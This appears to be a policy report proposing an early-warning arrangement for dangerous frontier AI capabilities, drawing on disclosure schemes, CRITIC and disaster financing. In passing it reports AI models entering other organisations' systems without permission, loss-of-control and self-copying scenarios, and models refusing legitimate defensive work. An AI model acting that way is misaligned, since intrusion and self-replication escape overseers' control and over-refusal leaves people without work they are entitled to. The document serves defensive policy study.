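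When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. If a developer takes seven months to conclude that a model is dangerous and then reports within 72 hours, it has met a strict deadline, but the report is still seven months late. New York partly addresses this by starting its 72-hour period when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A similar rule for capabilities could start the period when a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI used that standard for Astra and said so publicly the day after it was met.

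### A clearinghouse for capabilities

None of these rules requires a state office to pass a report on to the people who need to protect themselves. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and its first public summary, with company names removed, is due in 2028. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for passing such reports on to those who need them, developed through interviews with 66 people in governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations. "Dual-use" here means that a capability can serve both attack and defence.

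The proposal is modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately so that it can prepare a fix before the public hears. The proposal has three roles. Finders discover the capability and report it to a coordinator, preferably in government. They may be the developer's own staff, contracted evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. The coordinator decides which reports are serious. Defenders act on the reports, and include agencies, AI companies and private firms such as makers of custom DNA.

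A report would move as follows:

1. The finder tells the coordinator, and also the developer if the finder works elsewhere.
2. The coordinator judges how serious and urgent the report is, a step known as triage.
3. It passes serious reports to the agency responsible for that danger, such as CISA for hacking.
4. That agency repeats the tests if necessary and brings in other defenders.
5. The public hears once defenders have had time to prepare.

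A vague reporting duty can produce too many reports, so they need triage. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, where companies that fear liability may report more than investigators can handle. They recommend shared categories, like those security teams use to rank software flaws. For an AI capability, the coordinator could ask how many targets are exposed, how much skill an attacker would still need, who has access to the model and how long it would take to protect the targets.

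O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that becomes much better at hacking during training. The developer reports it, CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws in power grids and other infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

Events in 2026 closely followed the first half of that story. Anthropic found the ability before general release, restricted the model and let defenders use it to look for flaws. But Anthropic chose the defenders itself, and the outcome has been worse, because by November open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the reported flaws. A coordinator could have reached organisations that Anthropic did not know, but those organisations would still have had to write their own patches.

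Which agency should coordinate reporting is still disputed. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. The bureau gained experience as the main recipient of developers' test results under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But its main work is export control, so it has few ties to hospitals or water utilities. The cybersecurity agency CISA has those ties but knows much less about biology. Whichever agency Congress chose would mostly forward reports to others, which adds delay, but the arrangement is worthwhile if it reaches defenders who would otherwise hear late or not at all.

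### Twenty-four hours, or ten minutes

A proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would make the distinction between incidents and capabilities less important. *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case", a structured argument that a system does not threaten national security, for each frontier system they deploy. Anything that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

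Suppose a developer claims in its case that its model cannot take over a pump controller without expert help. If a tester later finds a way to make the model do this, that result is an incident, even though nobody has attacked a pump. The definition also avoids argument over whether a discovery is serious enough, because the developer has already written down which claims it relies on. But the developer chooses those claims, and a vague one such as "the model presents acceptable cyber risk" is hard for any test to weaken, so an agency would have to review the wording beforehand. A model still in testing could also fall outside the case, which covers deployed systems.

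A much faster system already exists for other kinds of danger. The American government's CRITIC channel aims to deliver urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials within ten minutes. NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* describes the delays that led to CRITIC. In October 1956, when Israel attacked Egypt, an alert from the agency's director took seven hours to leave the building.

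According to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, an article from the CIA's archives, an urgent message took an average of nine and a half hours to get from a reporter in the field to intelligence staff in Washington before the system started in July 1958. Within months the average was about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less. Better equipment helped, and so did the procedure. Officials had listed in advance which kinds of information were critical. Anyone in the field who came across such information marked the message CRITIC, and the main agencies in Washington received it at the same time and evaluated it before passing it to the White House.

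Some early reporters wrote far too much. One message ran to 3,000 groups (roughly, words), which would have taken 30 to 50 minutes to send on the equipment of the time. Another reporter addressed a message personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so aides had to wake him, and nobody else could receive it until he authorised its release. Some staff in Washington also expected every message to be momentous, although a single sign of Soviet hostility might mean little until analysts combined it with others. The system therefore needed people in the field to send reports that would often turn out to be unimportant.

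*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes adapting CRITIC for dangerous AI capabilities, in a scenario where the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent messages would go immediately to the president and the project's leaders, and staff would practise with drills. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the one for stopping work, so that leaders would hear of a danger while they could still choose how to respond.

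Ten-minute messages would save little time in most of the cases so far. CRITIC cut the average delay by more than eight hours, while Anthropic and METR took months to agree on what the evidence of faster research meant. Speed would matter more while agents were attacking other companies' computers. For slower dangers, the useful parts of CRITIC are the written list, the low threshold and the rule that a junior employee can send a report without a manager's approval. Private companies would have to be legally required to adopt them. Reporting would also be harder for their employees than for a diplomat reporting on Soviet troops, because the bad news would be about their own employer.

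### Why developers may keep quiet

A developer sees the evidence first and pays much of the immediate cost of acting on it. Suppose that reporting a capability would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million. If it considers only money, the fine for silence will change its mind only if:

chance of discovery × fine > cost of reporting

Even if discovery were certain, New York's highest penalty, $3 million, would not be enough to deter a company from staying silent. The EU's maximum for a company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, so a chance of discovery above 6.7% would be enough. Few companies decide on fines alone, since lawsuits and lost customers can cost much more. But all of these depend on someone discovering that the company didn't report, and a capability that only the developer has measured is easy to hide.

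O'Brien and colleagues found other reasons why dangerous capabilities go unreported. Companies fear that officials will leak trade secrets. Testers may break the law by proving that a capability exists, for example if a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons. Companies also worry that sharing results with competitors could violate antitrust law. These fears are reasonable, and governments could reduce them with secure channels and legal protection for anyone who reports in good faith.

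Companies sometimes report incidents even when they are not required to. According to Mascellino, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in testing. Outsiders cannot know how many such cases were never disclosed.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require developers to report critical incidents involving deployed models. That wording might not cover an attack by agents in an internal evaluation. But the proposal would also require regular outside assessments that include powerful models in internal use, and the findings would go to a federal institute. The institute would also test the most capable models before release, but could not block their release. This would clearly improve on state law for notification, because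 someone other than the developer would see the evidence.

### Redactions at Anthropic

The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic show how difficult it is to share such evidence. Anthropic let METR publish conclusions less reassuring than the company's own risk report, but not most of the evidence behind them.

Anthropic argues that publishing its research methods would increase the danger because competitors would use them. It had also given METR more access than any of the duties in the table would have required. The counterargument is that the same details are commercially valuable, so readers cannot tell from the redactions whether the company was protecting the public or its lead, though it may well have been doing both.

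Information withheld from the public can still go to the government, however. An agency with secure computers could read the full assessment without any competitor seeing it. New York's law lets developers redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security from the documents they must publish, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law would be stronger if it also required them to send that version to the state.

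### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

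Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Both could be partly true, because someone can raise a genuine safety concern and break a confidentiality rule in the same email. OpenAI also has good reason to control sensitive information, since details of how a model attacks computers could help an attacker. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Whichever account is right, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less to an outside evaluator.

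SB 53 extended whistleblower protections (Goodwin, 2025). The law covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. A private evaluator such as METR is not among those recipients. Developers that want outside evaluators to find problems could therefore put in writing what staff may tell those evaluators, and name someone to decide unclear cases within a day.

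Employees also need somewhere to take disagreements about what a result means. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. Such a panel would be particularly useful for AI, because people can reasonably interpret much of the evidence in different ways.

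### Telling defenders without telling attackers

Early disclosure gives defenders time, but attackers can also learn from it what to try. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders keep their head start as long as attackers either do not know that a capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Secrecy protects the first condition, and security around the model protects the second.

Secrecy weakens as more people are told. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

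1 − 0.99ⁿ, for n organisations

If each organisation told in confidence independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 39% for 50 organisations, about as many as first had access to Mythos Preview. It is 87% for 200, roughly the number after Anthropic expanded the programme. The 1% is a guess, but at any similar rate, a secret shared with thousands of hospitals would almost certainly leak. A coordinator can tell a few software makers privately, because their fixes protect everyone else. Once it has to tell the hospitals, it should assume that attackers will find out too.

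How much a leak matters depends on what it contains:

| Information | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A model has the ability | They can start preparing | Little, unless they can get such a model |
| Which products are exposed | They know what to fix first | Shows them where to look |
| How the attack works | Software makers need it to write a fix | They can use it at once |
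| How the developer trained the model | Almost none | Helps them or a competitor build another |

A developer can announce a dangerous capability early and withhold the details, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Once anyone can download a similar model, attackers can find the capability by testing the model themselves. Secrecy then protects nobody, and a hospital that never received a warning is still unprepared.

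Dangerous biological capabilities are harder to disclose safely than software flaws. A software maker can fix a flaw before publishing it, but a vaccine may take months or years to develop. Details of how a model helped to design a virus could stay dangerous long after the warning, so it makes sense to give them only to the few people developing countermeasures. The public can still learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

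Private disclosure also needs an end date, or it can become a way to avoid embarrassment. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A coordinator could set a similar limit for announcing that a capability exists, and require a written reason for each extension.

The rules can be public from the start. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* asked President Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. Officials have good reason to keep a particular model's results confidential, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing which agency receives the results, how soon it must pass them on, and to whom.

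## Triggers and actions agreed in advance

An agency that receives a report of a dangerous AI capability can lose weeks deciding how to respond. It could save much of that time by settling beforehand what evidence will make it act, what it will do and who will pay. A trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a specified action.

The argument for deciding beforehand has three premises:

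1. Deliberating after a warning uses up time that protection needs.
2. Officials put off early action because they fear blame for a false alarm.
3. Money that institutions release only after a disaster comes too late to prevent the damage.

### Testing the premises

Hurricane Ian supports the first premise, but it also shows that a written trigger may not be enough. Lee County used up its time deciding whether to follow its own plan. A trigger saves time only if the planned action starts automatically unless someone stops it.

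Deciding early also has a drawback, because the people who write a plan know less than the people who later receive the warning. The 1976 swine flu programme had this problem because officials committed to mass vaccination months before they needed to.

The evidence on blame is mixed. The CDC's director lost his post over swine flu, but WHO drew harsh criticism for acting late on Ebola. *The long road to acting ahead*, a 2026 review of early warning systems, lists a lack of political will among the reasons warnings have not reliably led to action, along with gaps in money, communication and local capacity, but political will covers much more than fear of blame. Officials probably find it easier to act early when they can point to an agreed rule, though this is a guess about their motives.

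The third premise has the best support. When Bangladesh had severe floods in 2019, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund approved money for cash payments 35 days after the water peaked, and households received it about 100 days after the peak (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*). In 2020, when the agencies had a plan ready, the fund released money 14 days before the peak, and most recipients had their cash several days before it.

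In 2019, however, approval took only 35 of the 100 days, and the other 65 passed between approval and payment. In 2020 the agencies also had lists of vulnerable households and could pay them by mobile phone. Money set aside in advance would not have been enough without these preparations.

### Forecast-based financing

Aid agencies call this kind of arrangement forecast-based financing, or anticipatory action. The partners agree in advance on the money, the forecast that releases it and each organisation's role, as the German Red Cross's *What is Forecast-based Financing?* explains. They write these terms into an early action protocol, which specifies when to activate, what to do and with what resources, according to PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols*.

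The 2020 scheme in Bangladesh had a two-stage trigger, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity*. The first stage used an early, less reliable forecast and started only cheap preparatory work, ten days before a predicted flood of a size expected once in five years. The second stage released the cash five days before the peak. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, then sent about $53 to each of 23,434 households, enough for roughly two weeks' food.

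These schemes are now well established. The Anticipation Hub, a network for people who work on them, counts $248 million in pre-agreed funding in 2024. That year the World Food Programme had arrangements covering 6.2 million people in 43 countries. It released help 13 times when triggers were met, reaching 1.3 million people.

### What early cash achieved

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early cash does more good than the same cash later. Villages were randomly assigned to receive the cash early or later, and every household received a flood warning.

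| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early cash | From two days after the flood peak | Two days before the peak |
| Later cash | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak |

Before the later payments went out, households that had received cash early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption. They were also 0.10 standard deviations less depressed and 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives. These differences disappeared once the other households had their money, and were still absent in a final survey.

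Christian and colleagues count this as an overall gain, since the early group was better off for a while and no worse off afterwards. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) are more cautious in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, writing that the total gain "may be modest at best". Both readings fit the results. The trial did not test false alarms, because severe floods followed the trigger in both countries. In Nepal even the early cash arrived after the flood peak, so the trial there tested fast relief rather than aid in advance.

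Humphrey and Kurtz find that early money helps more when people can use it to prevent a loss that later aid cannot undo. In Mongolia, $236 paid before an extreme winter helped poorer herders keep enough animals alive to continue herding. Payment size also mattered in Somalia, where households that received $210 at once before a drought lost fewer animals, but $70 a month for three months had no clear effect on losses, probably because fodder and veterinary care have to be paid for up front.

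The benefit of acting early also varies in AI. A hospital gains little from installing a fix a week early if nobody attacks during that week, while a developer that holds back a dangerous open-weight model prevents a release it could never reverse.

### Acting in vain

When a forecast releases money and no disaster follows, aid workers call it "acting in vain". The partners in forecast-based financing accept this as an expected cost when they set the trigger. The German Red Cross argues that the benefits of early action outweigh this cost over time, which is the cost-loss rule applied to a long series of forecasts. Mackie similarly argues in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on warnings, that fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down.

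The German Red Cross cites insurers' estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness saves four to seven dollars in relief. These estimates cover preparedness in general, so they are not evidence of whether a particular trigger is set at the right level.

The harm from acting in vain depends on the action. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2015) therefore proposes a method for choosing actions that takes this risk into account. A family given cash before a predicted flood can still buy food with it if the flood never comes, but a herder who sells animals ahead of a drought that doesn't happen has given up part of a livelihood. During the 2021 drought in the Horn of Africa, many Somali herders knew the forecast but hesitated to sell, partly for this reason.

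### If-then commitments

The if-then commitments in AI developers' safety policies have the same basic form, with a dangerous ability as the trigger and safeguards as the action. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Holden Karnofsky formalised the idea in 2024 and argued that it lets people prepare without first agreeing on whether the danger is close. All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 included safeguards for released models. Nine had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development.

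| | Flood cash in Bangladesh | Developers' safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Forecasts from flood models | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Action | Cash for listed households | Tighter security and limits on use |
| Money | Set aside in a UN fund | Not among the policies' common elements |
| Who agrees to the plan | Several organisations | The developer |

A large company may not need a separate fund, since it can pay for its own safeguards. The fund matters more for others, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, because no developer's policy ensures that they can afford to respond when a model crosses a threshold.

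### When nobody can rule out a crossing

A trigger can require proof that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can take effect as soon as tests no longer show that the model is below that threshold. Anthropic used the second, precautionary kind when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not clearly rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied its next level of protection, ASL-3. This made the model's weights harder to steal and its safeguards harder to get around.

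OpenAI took the same approach that July with ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its High level.

Suppose tests rule out an ability in January, give unclear results from April and confirm the ability in October. A precautionary trigger starts safeguards in April, six months earlier than one that requires proof. If the October tests show that the model lacks the ability, users will have faced six months of unnecessary restrictions.

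Precautionary triggers therefore suit protections that cause fairly little disruption and are easy to undo, such as the biology filters that Anthropic later loosened on Claude Fable 5. Halting development would be far more disruptive. A company that halted whenever it could not rule out a danger might also struggle to restart, because tests can seldom prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Developers that changed their commitments

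Developers can change the commitments they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

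The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited a collective action problem, since a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful ones. METR's policy director worried that giving up all-or-nothing thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger rises gradually and no single step causes alarm.

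Some revision is reasonable, because Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, when there was much less evidence about what models could do, and bad thresholds should be changed. The collective action problem is also real. But a government cannot plan around a pause that a company may cancel when it becomes expensive. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2025 let them release their models on schedule, while the pause that Anthropic dropped could have weakened its position in the market. The 2025 cases are therefore good evidence that companies will take moderate precautions, but weak evidence that they will pause.

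### What governments have ready

China already has an emergency framework that AI could fit into. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase, including these:

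| Phase | Possible measure for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set thresholds and plan safeguards for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test regularly; cloud companies watch for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Companies suspend access to a dangerous model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators look for causes without assigning blame; staff rehearse |

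Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies, their name for developers' if-then commitments, in the first two phases. Chinese developers must already register public AI services and pass a security assessment. The current standard lists 31 risks, but most concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Under the proposal, regulators would also require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic dangers. The idea is not new to Chinese regulators, since a 2024 draft of the standard mentioned self-replicating AI and biological weapons.

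Under this proposal, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before registering it, because registration applies only to services for the public. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, and for those a test before release is the last good chance to act.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered how the US government should respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and a biological weapon made with the help of an open-weight model. They noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They recommended written plans with triggers, regular drills, a hotline with trained staff and a clearer division of work between agencies. In the first scenario, they think the government should halt development, secure the model's weights and convene experts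 within 48 hours. The government should establish in advance which official can order the halt.

Since 2024, the government has issued the executive order on early access to models and created the White House's AI task force, among other changes. The recommendations are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a description of what the government lacks today.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The national risk register treats AI as a long-term problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Ranking risks can also lead planners to prepare for the wrong version of a disaster. A flu pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did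 not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. This approach could work for AI because the assessment covers what the state can do in any kind of emergency. But the government has no AI scenarios to test those capabilities against, and it has not named a body to work out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

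### A registry of plans

Plans that look sensible on their own can fail together if each organisation expects another to act first. Suppose someone steals a model and runs it on rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut it down. The cloud company plans to wait for a legal order, and the agency that could issue one plans to wait for a technical report from the developer. The model keeps running while the cloud company and the agency wait.

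*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Access to the plans could be restricted.

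Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. The bond would give them a financial reason to follow their plans, but someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, and a company that stood to lose money would have a reason to dispute the ruling.

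Mengesha also warns that organisations may file detailed plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Drills would help to expose both problems. A small registry with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises would be enough to find conflicts like the one over the stolen model.

### When the parties dispute the trigger

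A trigger does not lead to action if the parties cannot agree on whether a model has met its condition. For example, METR and Anthropic interpreted the evidence on Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold differently for months. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could contribute to preventing a shared catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

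Flood schemes largely avoid this problem. In Nepal the trigger uses a forecast from a European public service, so neither the donor nor the aid agency can easily dispute it. An AI developer could likewise tie its trigger to a score on a fixed test. That would reduce disputes, but the score might stop reflecting the danger as models and testing methods change.

Another reply is that many preparations would be useful in most emergencies, so governments can make them without waiting for a trigger. Mengesha and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot published in August 2026. They wrote scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each danger, they varied three features of the scenarios, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid planning for only the most familiar cases. They also listed 65 things a government might need to be able to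 do.

For each scenario, they judged whether a capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated how much it would help and how much harm it would cause. A "no-regret" capability helps without causing severe side effects.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. A government could therefore start by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and building contacts with developers and allies, before deciding which danger is most likely. All but one of the response capabilities rated would need advance preparation in most cases. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of these capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

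These results are only illustrative. The team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. "Mobilising institutions" is also likely to seem useful in almost any scenario, partly because it is such a broad capability. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

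The reply therefore works well for contact lists, drills and legal preparation, which cost little and need no trigger. It works less well for shutting down a widely used model, which may be decisive but would harm many people if the alarm were false. Before such a step is needed, the parties should agree on who will judge the evidence, because they are unlikely to agree once a company's release depends on the answer.

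## An early-warning arrangement for frontier AI

Outbreak response, weather warning and disaster aid each offer part of a solution for putting protections against dangerous AI capabilities in place sooner. The arrangement proposed here combines those parts with rules that some AI developers already follow. It is based on the evidence, but no government runs it, and its deadlines are judgements rather than findings.

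One public agency runs the system. Once a developer cannot rule out that a model has a listed dangerous ability, it has to tell the agency within 24 hours. Outside testers and the developer's own employees may also report to the agency.

### Three alert levels

The agency issues outlooks, watches and warnings, as American weather forecasters do. Each level requires costlier action than the one below it, so under the cost-loss rule it needs stronger evidence.

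| | Outlook | Watch | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Trends or easier tests suggest that a model could gain a named ability within 12 months | Nobody can rule out that a particular model has the ability | Independent testers have repeated the result, and serious harm could come before people would normally be protected |
| **Who decides** | The agency's forecasters, monthly | The duty officer, within 48 hours; if nobody decides, the watch starts anyway | One named official, on a panel's written advice, within 48 hours of the new results |
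| **Who hears** | Everyone | The developer, testers and whoever can build protection; the public learns only that a watch is in force | Everyone exposed, then the public |
| **Default action** | Organisations list exposed systems and line up contractors | The developer restricts the model; software makers start on fixes; testers repeat the tests | Organisations install the fix or disconnect; a fund pays for those that cannot afford it |
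| **Deadline** | 60 days | Restrictions in 24 hours; new tests in 21 days for hacking, 45 for biology | A date at least 30 days before harm is expected |
| **Expiry** | 6 months | 60 days | 90 days, renewable until checks find that protection is in place |

The watch starts by default because Lee County had a written trigger and still lost a night deciding whether to use it. The duty officer can cancel a watch at any time but has to give a written reason. An alert expires unless the agency renews it in writing, so a restriction can't continue just because people forgot about it.

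OpenAI has already done something close to the watch's default action. It delayed Astra in August 2026, and days later it gave vetted defenders a version of an existing model that refused fewer hacking requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It is sensible to restrict one model for the public while loosening another for defenders, because many defenders had complained that frontier models refused legitimate work.

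The agency keeps a public log. Each entry gives the dates of the seven moments from crossing to possible harm, the probability the agency stated and, later, what happened. The agency immediately publishes the date a watch starts, and publishes the other dates within 90 days. The log includes reports that led to no alert, since otherwise an official could suppress a report without leaving a record.

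Drills take place twice a year. In one, the agency messages every contact without notice and counts the replies. If 600 of 1,000 hospitals answer within a day, it has 400 contacts to correct before a real emergency. In the other, a few hospitals and utilities disconnect a system and run without it, because people can thoroughly rehearse an action that is wrong. Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?*, want organisations to get used to imagining unlikely failures with serious consequences, so one drill a year should involve something that has never happened.

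### A real hacking ability

Suppose a new model can break into remote-access software that 1,000 hospitals use, and open-weight models will match it in six months. All dates below are in 2027.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | −56 | The agency issues an outlook for attacks on remote-access software |
| March 1 | 0 | The ability becomes detectable |
| March 22 | 21 | The developer can no longer rule it out |
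| March 23 | 22 | The developer tells the agency |
| March 25 | 24 | The watch starts, and the software's maker begins a fix |
| April 15 | 45 | Independent testers repeat the result |
| April 16 | 46 | The agency issues a warning |
| May 24 | 84 | The fix is ready |
| July 23 | 144 | The last hospital has installed it |
| August 30 | 182 | Anyone can download a model with the same ability |

The hospitals finish 38 days early with the arrangement, but could easily finish four months late without it. The comparison below uses the early delays from the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which were 42 days up to Anthropic's announcement and 64 more until CISA's order to federal agencies. It allows 200 days for protective work, which may be optimistic given how slowly open-source maintainers have patched their software.

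| Stage | Days without the arrangement | Days with it | Days saved | Result if this saving is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 21 | 9 | 29 days early |
| Notification | 12 | 1 | 11 | 27 days early |
| Decision | 64 | 2 | 62 | 24 days late |
| Protective work | 200 | 120 | 80 | 42 days late |
| **Total** | **306** | **144** | **162** | |

Protective work saves the most time, 80 days. Listing exposed systems and hiring contractors during the outlook saves 50 of those days, and a fund that pays for extra engineers to install the fix saves the other 30. Writing the fix takes 60 days either way. The decision saves almost as much time because the software's maker starts work under the watch, three weeks before anyone has confirmed the danger.

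The hospitals would otherwise be 124 days late, and they need both savings to get the fix in time. Faster detection and notification are useful here but not essential. They would matter more than these two savings for a hazard that developers are slow to recognise, such as faster AI research. The results also depend on the assumed numbers. If open-weight developers caught up in four months instead of six, the hospitals would be about three weeks late even with the arrangement, and some would have to disconnect the software until they had the fix.

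The costs favour acting early. Suppose the outlook costs $1 million, the watch $9 million and the warning $40 million, while the slower response would cost $40 million altogether. The arrangement then adds $10 million. If attackers would do $5 million of damage a day while every hospital was exposed, and proportionally less as hospitals installed the fix, the slower response would allow:

(34 days fully exposed + 90 days × ½) × $5 million = $395 million

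The extra $10 million is worth spending if the chance of such attacks is above about 2.5%. This estimate excludes the cost of running the agency, which would be spread across other alerts too.

### A false biological alarm

On June 7, a different developer finds that people with basic science training write much better laboratory plans for making a dangerous virus when they use its new model. It tells the agency on June 8, and a watch starts on June 10. The developer blocks most biology questions, and companies that make custom DNA check orders more closely.

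An independent team then checks the plans step by step and finds that they read well but would fail at the same point as plans written without the model. The original graders had rewarded confident writing. The agency cancels the watch on July 22, after 42 days, and publishes the reason.

If the restrictions cost the developer, biologists and DNA makers a total of $500,000 a day for 42 days, and the new tests cost $3 million, the false alarm costs $24 million. If the restrictions would have prevented an average loss of $2 billion had the ability been real, imposing them was still a good decision as long as the chance that the ability was real was above 1.2%.

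With only one alert level, the agency might have gone straight to a full warning, with hospitals clearing wards and governments buying medicines for another $150 million. The restrictions might have lasted six months and cost about $90 million without a deadline for new tests. Each week cut from testing saves $3.5 million, so the quickest way to reduce the cost of a false alarm is to pay for more testers.

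### Where the comparison with natural hazards fails

Unlike a hurricane forecast, a warning about an AI ability can affect the danger itself. Attackers may try what the warning describes, and rival developers may learn that the ability is within reach. But developers can also restrict the model, so the arrangement calls for doing that first and giving technical details only to people who need them. Because these protections may prevent the predicted harm, the log needs separate scores for the claim that the model has the ability and the claim that attacks will follow.

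Weather forecasters are also close to neutral. The National Hurricane Center doesn't sell storm protection, but AI developers sell both the models that create the danger and tools to defend against it. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a "global surge" in AI-powered cyber defence during what they considered a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). The window may well be narrow, since open-weight models were only about half a year behind the leading models in hacking. But a hospital manager could reasonably wonder whether the letter was a warning or an advertisement, so the developer in this arrangement reports evidence but does not choose the alert level.

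Calibration is a harder problem. Hurricane forecasters base the width of their forecast cone on hundreds of past errors, while an AI agency might issue only four watches a year. If it gave each watch a 50% chance of being right, then after five years, between about 28% and 72% of its 20 watches could have come true by chance even if its estimates were perfect. The log will therefore provide little evidence of the agency's accuracy for years, though it will reveal slow stages much sooner.

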